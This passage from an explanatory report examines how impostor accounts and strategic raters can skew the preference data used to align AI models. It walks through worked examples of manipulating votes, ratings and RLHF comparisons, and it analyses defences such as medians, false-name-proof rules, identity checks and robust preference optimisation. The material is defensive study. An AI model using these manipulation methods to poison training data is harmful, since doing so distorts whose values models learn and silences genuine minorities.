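The project can't rely on this difference to catch the fake accounts. Real people's answers should vary more, but the person with ten accounts can easily add some variation on minor questions. The villagers may not think to do so, because they have nothing to hide.

### Who sets the standard

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) argues that developers cannot avoid these judgements by asking participants which kinds of organising they consider fair. Baum defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes society's combined values in favour of the person who takes it. This includes both killing one's opponents and teaching an ethics class that changes students' minds. Because some manipulation is good and some is bad, the designers of an AI system need a standard for telling them apart.

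The argument against taking that standard from participants is that it would be circular. The designers must combine participants' values to learn which kinds of manipulation the group would accept. But they must decide which kinds to allow before they can combine the values, and that decision affects the result.

Suppose 13 impostors have joined the earlier group of 20 real members, and the project asks all 33 people whether it should count those who can't confirm their membership. All the impostors and 6 of the real members say yes, and the other 14 real members say no. The proposal passes by 19 to 14 if everyone's vote counts, but fails by 14 to 6 if only confirmed members vote. Either way, the voters approve the rule that gave them the vote, so the votes alone cannot settle which rule is right. The dispute over the Sámi electoral roll in Finland is circular in the same way.

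Baum's argument is less damaging when the disputed participants don't affect the answer. Suppose the project also asks whether people may sell their votes. If 18 of the 20 real members say no and everyone else says yes, a ban wins 18 to 15 with the impostors and 18 to 2 without them. The developer can then truthfully say under either rule that the group's own values support the ban.

This still relies partly on the designers' judgement, because they choose which rules to compare. If they had also considered admitting 20 more of the impostors' friends, the ban might have lost. Baum points out that designers could instead use an ethical framework that doesn't depend on combining people's values, but they would have to choose that framework themselves.

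A developer can at least set its rules about accounts, payment and group membership before it sees any votes, and publish its reasons. It can then recalculate the results under other reasonable rules and report which conclusions change. The villagers would still not know whether the developer's rules were right, but they could see whether the result depended on them.

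## Aggregation rules that limit what false participants can do

Identity checks and tests for coordination will miss some false participants. A project can limit their effect by choosing its aggregation rule carefully, but rules that ignore unusual answers also ignore some genuine ones.

### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose ten people rate a chatbot's response 7 out of 10 and three false participants rate it 0. The mean falls from 7 to 5.4, but the median, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays at 7. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest ratings and averages the rest, also stays at 7 if it drops three from each end.

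A rule's breakdown point is the share of false answers it can withstand before the people giving them can move the result as far as they like. The median's breakdown point is one half. In the example, nine zeros would leave the median at 7, and eleven would move it to 0. A trimmed mean's breakdown point is the share of answers it drops from each end. An ordinary mean's is zero, because a single answer can move it any distance if the scale has no limit. On a scale from 0 to 10, however, one false answer among 1,000 moves the mean by at most 0.01.

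False answers can shift the median well before they reach its breakdown point. If the ten people had answered 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9 and 10, three zeros would lower the median from 7 to 6. If six people had rated the response 9 and five had rated it 1, two more 1s would lower the median from 9 to 1. Below the breakdown point, the median stays within the range of the genuine answers, but in a divided group that range may cover most of the scale.

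On a yes/no question, the median is the majority answer, so the 13 impostors who reversed the majority in the earlier group of 20 also reversed the median, though they made up only 39 per cent of the voters. Conitzer and Yokoo (2010), in *Using Mechanism Design to Prevent False-Name Manipulations*, point out that someone who can open enough accounts can set a mean or median rating to almost any value.

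### Rules that never reward a lie

Another approach is to remove people's reasons for answering falsely. A rule is strategyproof if no participant can get a result they prefer by misreporting their views, whatever the others do.

The mean fails this test. In an example from Conitzer and Yokoo, a person thinks a product deserves 7, sees that the average so far is 6, and rates it 10 to pull the average up. Under a median, the person would gain nothing by exaggerating, because 7 and 10 both count as one answer above 6. An answer below 6 could only move the median further from 7. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, note that the median is strategyproof if preferences are single-peaked, meaning roughly that the options lie on a line and everyone prefers options closer to their favourite.

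Many choices between AI responses don't fit on a line. For these, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no voting rule that avoids chance can meet all three of these conditions:

- It is strategyproof.
- Every option can win if people vote for it in the right way.
- More than one person's ranking can affect the result.

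Any such rule that takes several people's preferences into account and allows any option to win will sometimes reward lying. The theorem does not apply to majority voting between two options, which is strategyproof.

Adding chance to a voting rule helps only a little. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes That Mix Voting with Chance*, proved that every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over simpler rules. Under each of these, either only one person can affect the outcome or only two fixed options can win. For example, a project could pick a participant at random and adopt their favourite option, a method called random dictatorship. It could also pick two options at random and hold a majority vote between them.

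### Rules that never reward an extra account

These results assume that each person takes part once. A rule is false-name-proof if nobody can gain by taking part through several accounts. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara studied this property in auctions in 2004, and Conitzer and Yokoo illustrate the problem with two items for sale. One bidder offers $100 for the pair. A rival who values the pair at $80 should lose, but opens two accounts and uses each to bid $80 for a different item. The two bids total $160, so they beat the $100 offer. Each winner in this type of auction pays the lowest bid that would still have won, which is $20 per account, so the rival gets both items for $40. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no false-name-proof auction for combinations of items can always give them to the people who value them most.

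For voting, the consequences are worse. Take a rule for choosing between A and B that treats both options alike and never makes anyone better off by staying away. Suppose it is also false-name-proof:

1. One person who supports A must not gain from a second account, so a second vote for A cannot raise A's chance of winning.
2. The second vote cannot lower A's chance either, or a supporter of A would sometimes do better by not voting.
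3. A therefore has the same chance with 1 vote as with 100, provided B's votes stay the same.
4. With one vote each, A and B have equal chances, because the rule treats them alike. They must also have equal chances when A has 100 votes and B has 1.

The best rule of this kind is to adopt an option if everyone votes for it and otherwise toss a coin. In the earlier group, a vote of 16 to 4 would lead to a coin toss, as would a single dissenter among 1,000 people.

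Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, proved a version for any number of options. Every rule that meets these conditions ignores the votes with some fixed probability and picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and chooses the one that every voter prefers, or tosses a coin between them if voters disagree. Random dictatorship does not qualify because each extra account raises its owner's chance of being picked.

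The requirement remains severe even if the attacker can only repeat the same vote. *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) proves that if people may hold any preferences, no non-random rule can prevent this manipulation, encourage everyone to vote and treat all options alike at the same time. The paper also discusses votes on a set of items, such as a list of principles. Two rules are safe there if a person's view of each principle doesn't depend on which others are on the list. One includes a principle if at least one person wants it, and the other includes it only if everyone does. Extra accounts give an attacker no more power, because a single account can already add any principle under the first rule and block any principle under the second.

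### Costly accounts and selective checks

The impossibility result assumes that extra accounts are free. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule for two options when each extra account has a cost c, measured as a share of what winning is worth to the person. If both options have votes, the leading option wins with this probability, up to a maximum of 1:

1/2 + c × (its lead in votes)

If c is 5 per cent, each extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most five percentage points, which is no more than the vote costs. A lead of ten votes makes victory certain, so an option ahead by 16 votes to 4 would win. If voters' preferences are independent, the rule almost always picks the majority's choice in a large population, because very close results are rare.

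The rule works poorly against someone with a lot at stake. If an account costs $5 and the result is worth $10,000 to a company, c is 0.0005, and a 16-to-4 majority would have only a 50.6 per cent chance of winning. When a survey pays participants more than it costs to open an account, no voting rule can remove the reason to open another.

Several people can also share the cost of an extra account that benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer designed a rule that resists this, but it often picks the less popular option. If c is 10 per cent and between a third and two-thirds of people prefer A, it does so at least 40 per cent of the time in very large populations.

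A project can also check only as many identities as it needs to confirm the result. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a method by Conitzer in which the project checks one more voter on the winning side than there are voters on the losing side. Suppose one person with 13 false accounts produces a 17-to-16 majority against a principle. The project asks all 17 opponents for identification. The attacker can respond for only one account, so the project removes the other 12, and the principle leads 16 to 5. The project then checks six supporters, and if all six respond, the principle wins.

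Like other identity checks, this method would not stop 13 separate impostors, and it removes genuine people who refuse to identify themselves. If the project happened to ask 11 or more of the principle's 16 supporters to identify themselves and they refused out of fear, the result could change again.

### A margin in favour of the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, avoid the impossibility result by treating the status quo differently from the other options. They accept that some accounts are fake and aim for two guarantees, safety and liveness. Safety means that fake accounts cannot change the status quo against the will of the genuine majority. Liveness means that genuine voters can change it if enough of them agree, whatever the fake accounts do.

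Let σ be the share of votes that come from fake accounts. In the worst case, all of the fakes support a proposal. To be sure that most genuine voters also support it, the proposal needs more than σ + (1 − σ)/2 of all votes, which simplifies to:

1/2 + σ/2

Suppose 100 accounts vote and 20 of them are fake, so a proposal needs more than 60 votes to pass. If all 20 fake accounts support it, at least 41 of the 80 genuine voters must also support it. If all 20 oppose it, it needs 61 genuine votes, so a change that 60 genuine voters (75 per cent) want would fail.

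| Fake share of votes | Share of all votes a proposal must exceed | Genuine support it must exceed if every fake opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% |
| 5% | 52.5% | 55% |
| 10% | 55% | 61% |
| 20% | 60% | 75% |
| 30% | 65% | 93% |
| one third | 67% | 100% |

Once a third of the votes are fake, the attacker can block every change. The rule still prevents the attacker from imposing one.

In a small group, this protection makes blocking easier. If 16 of the earlier group's 20 members want a change, it would pass by simple majority against as many as 11 fake votes. Under the safer rule, 6 fake votes are enough to stop it, even if the project knows exactly how many votes are fake. But the safer rule also prevents fake votes from ever passing a change that 16 members oppose, which 13 fake votes could do under a simple majority.

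The project also has to estimate σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest examining a random sample of voters, but this works badly for a small group. In the earlier example with 49 declared members, checking 15 of them gave an estimated impostor share of 32 to 84 per cent. Almost all of that range is above one third, so a cautious developer would have to leave everything as it was.

Non-voters make it harder to secure both guarantees. Meir, Shapiro and colleagues (2020) proved in *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* that a vote on one proposal can have both only if 3σ + 2μ < 1. Here μ is the share of non-voters, and both σ and μ are measured against everyone, including non-voters and fakes. If 10 per cent are fake, fewer than 35 per cent can stay away. If the genuine people who vote are a random sample of all genuine people, the condition becomes 3σ + μ < 1, which means that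 fakes must cast less than a third of the votes.

Only a tiny fraction of any population takes part in a value collection, so these collections could meet only the condition for random participation. Even inviting people at random would not fully meet it, because those who accept are not a random sample.

A similar rule exists for numerical settings. Suppose a developer asks how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10. The current setting is 4, and 11 people answer 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10 and 10. The median is 7. If up to two answers may be fake, the rule of Shahaf and colleagues drops the two highest and takes the median of the rest, which is 6. Since 6 is still above 4, the setting rises to 6. The rule drops the two answers of 10 even if they came from genuine participants.

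An AI model's status quo is the behaviour it already has from its developer and earlier training data. Zhang and colleagues found that leading models lean towards secular values. A religious minority that wanted different replies would therefore need the extra votes, while people content with the current replies would not.

### Training on comparisons from strategic raters

A developer training a model has to infer each person's preferences from comparisons, not just count votes. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Kleine Buening and colleagues, examines raters who misreport their preferences to steer the trained model towards what they want.

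In an example adapted from the paper, one rater cares only about brevity and another only about politeness. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, while response B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on politeness. If both raters are honest, A is worth 1 in total and B is worth 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A. But the first rater can pretend to dislike politeness as much as they like brevity. A then appears to be worth 0 to them, and the apparent totals become 0.5 for A and 0.75 for B. The model learns to give B, which raises the first rater's true benefit from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the other rater's from 0.5 to 0.

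Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that MaxMin-RLHF, the method that serves the worst-off group, can be manipulated in this way. Under another method, which maximises total benefit, one strategic rater can in the worst case make the trained model almost worthless to the raters as a whole.

Their main negative theorem follows from the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. With k raters, any strategyproof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit in the worst case, however much data it has. For 20 raters, that is 5 per cent. A method that always follows one rater's preferences is strategyproof, for example, but may give the other 19 nothing. The loss would be much smaller if the raters largely agreed.

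To do better, the researchers accept a small incentive to lie and add assumptions. Their method has three steps:

1. Estimate from each rater's comparisons how much weight that rater gives to each feature of a response, such as brevity, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across raters.
3. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights within the margins of error.

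With d features and n comparisons per rater, the most a rater can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), so four times as many comparisons would halve this limit. If the raters are honest, the model's shortfall from the best possible average benefit is at most proportional to

√(d/k) + k√(d/n)

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how well the comparisons cover the behaviour the developer wants. More raters reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many raters, each rater would have to make 100 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. The median annotator in Community Alignment completed only 26 conversations, so the guarantee would probably mean little at that scale.

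The proofs assume that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, that the developer can adjust each feature independently, and that each rater's comparisons cover the full range of possible behaviour. They also assume that the raters represent the population, which rules out impostors. The main text contains no experiment.

The benefit guarantee also requires the median weight to be close to the average weight, which may not be true for values held mainly by a minority. Suppose 15 of 100 raters give respect for ancestral land a weight of 10, and the other 85 give it 0. The average weight is 1.5 but the median is 0, so the model would learn to give the subject no weight. Adding more raters in the same proportions would not change this.

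A follow-up by Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (August 2026), *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, separates the choice of rule from the problem of estimating preferences. It assumes that the developer already has each person's reported preferences, again as weighted sums of features. For every pair of responses the model will have to choose between, the developer works out which one each person would pick and counts the votes. The researchers proved that this rule is strategyproof. Only the direction of a preference counts, so exaggerating its strength achieves nothing.

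They proved the same for random dictatorship, and showed that one model can reproduce its average effects on people's welfare. Random dictatorship suits pluralism better than a median does, because a group with 15 per cent of the participants would decide the outcome 15 per cent of the time. But every false account gains influence immediately. The first impostor to join the group of 20 would have a 1 in 21 chance of deciding for the group, and 13 impostors would together have a 39 per cent chance. Under majority voting on a principle with 16 supporters, the first 11 impostors would have no effect.

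Wojtowicz and colleagues use real preferences about kidney allocation, food donations, language-model responses and trolley dilemmas to illustrate the effects on welfare. They also derive methods that maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any group. This limit could protect a minority from being outvoted, but impostors who claimed to belong to the minority would help define what counts as harm to it.

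### Paying or charging raters

Some researchers use money to encourage honesty. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) considers a developer who asks several groups for their preferences and trains a model to maximise their total benefit. It shows that without payments, groups have a reason to misreport their preferences in most circumstances. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), such work builds on VCG, a method in which people pay only if their statement changes the result.

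In the brevity and politeness example, VCG would charge the first rater for the harm the lie does to the other rater. The other rater loses 0.5, so the liar would pay 0.5 to gain 0.25 and would do better by being honest. But the liar could open a second account and make the same false statement from both. If either account were removed, B would still lead by 0.75 to 0.5, so neither account changes the result on its own and neither pays anything. As in the auction, payments therefore cannot replace a check for duplicate accounts. Kleine Buening and colleagues also consider payments impractical in many real settings.

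Other schemes pay raters according to how their answers compare with other people's. The simplest, output agreement, pays two people when their answers match. Suppose, as before, that a group makes up 2 per cent of the sample, and that 80 per cent of its members support a principle, compared with 20 per cent of everyone else. A supporter in the small group would match a randomly chosen participant about 21 per cent of the time by answering honestly and 79 per cent by lying, so the scheme would reward supporters in that group for hiding their views.

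*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) seeks a rule that gives honest workers more influence or money over many rounds. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe earlier work by Hao and Duan that does this by identifying the most accurate rater and adjusting everyone's weight. This makes sense for questions with a correct answer, but on questions of value, a member of a minority could look inaccurate just for disagreeing.

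### When the unusual answers are genuine

Another line of work makes training less sensitive to false data. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes methods that tolerate a limited number of reversed comparisons, even when an attacker chooses which ones to reverse. This is a problem for pluralism because a small group with unusual preferences can look exactly like an attack. If reversing any 1 per cent of the comparisons would barely change a model, a group that supplied 1 per cent of them could barely change it either.

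One per cent of the comparisons in Community Alignment is about 2,300. Participants averaged about 65 each, so the two Brazilian annotators who identified as Indigenous probably supplied about 130. A method that tolerated 2,300 false comparisons would leave these two people with almost no influence.

Trimmed means have the same problem. Suppose 20 people rate a joke about a religious figure. Sixteen rate it 8, two members of the religion rate it 0, and two fakes rate it 10 to promote such jokes. The mean of the 18 genuine ratings is 7.1, and the fakes raise it to 7.4. A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest ratings removes both fakes and both members of the religion, which gives 8, the same as the median. Both methods move the result about three times as far from the genuine mean as the fakes did.

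A developer can instead apply the rule within each declared group, so that members' ratings are no longer unusual. The table shows the results if 20 real members rate the joke 2 and impostors in their group rate it 8. The trimmed mean drops the highest fifth and the lowest fifth of the ratings, with the number dropped from each end rounded down.

| Impostors among the declared members | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
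|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 3 (13%) | 2.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 13 (39%) | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2 |
| 29 (59%) | 5.6 | 5.9 | 8 |

The median works well until impostors outnumber real members, after which it reflects only the impostors' opinion. The mean is then the better choice because it still partly reflects what real members think. With a false-claim rate of 3 per cent, a within-group median would protect a group that makes up 10 per cent of the sample, but not one that makes up 2 per cent.

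Limiting the influence of extreme ratings can also silence minorities within the group. If 4 of the 20 real members liked the joke and rated it 8, the group's mean would be 3.2, but the median and the trimmed mean would both be 2. Shahaf and colleagues suggest suppressing the most influential voters in quadratic voting, but for the same reason, this could remove the people with strong feelings whom that method is meant to help.

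*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses whether developers should remove people who give many unexpected answers, and whether they should preserve disagreement or average it out. The paper finds that developers make these choices very differently and often give only partial reasons or none. Removing people is easier to defend when a question has a correct answer, such as whether a response contains an arithmetic error. It is harder to defend when developers ask a group for its values, because an unexpected answer may be the information they most need.

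Developers could report both the mean and the median for each group and investigate when they differ. But in the group of 20, a gap of 1.2 points could come from either four real members who liked the joke or five impostors who rated it 8. To tell which, the developer would have to find out who gave those ratings.
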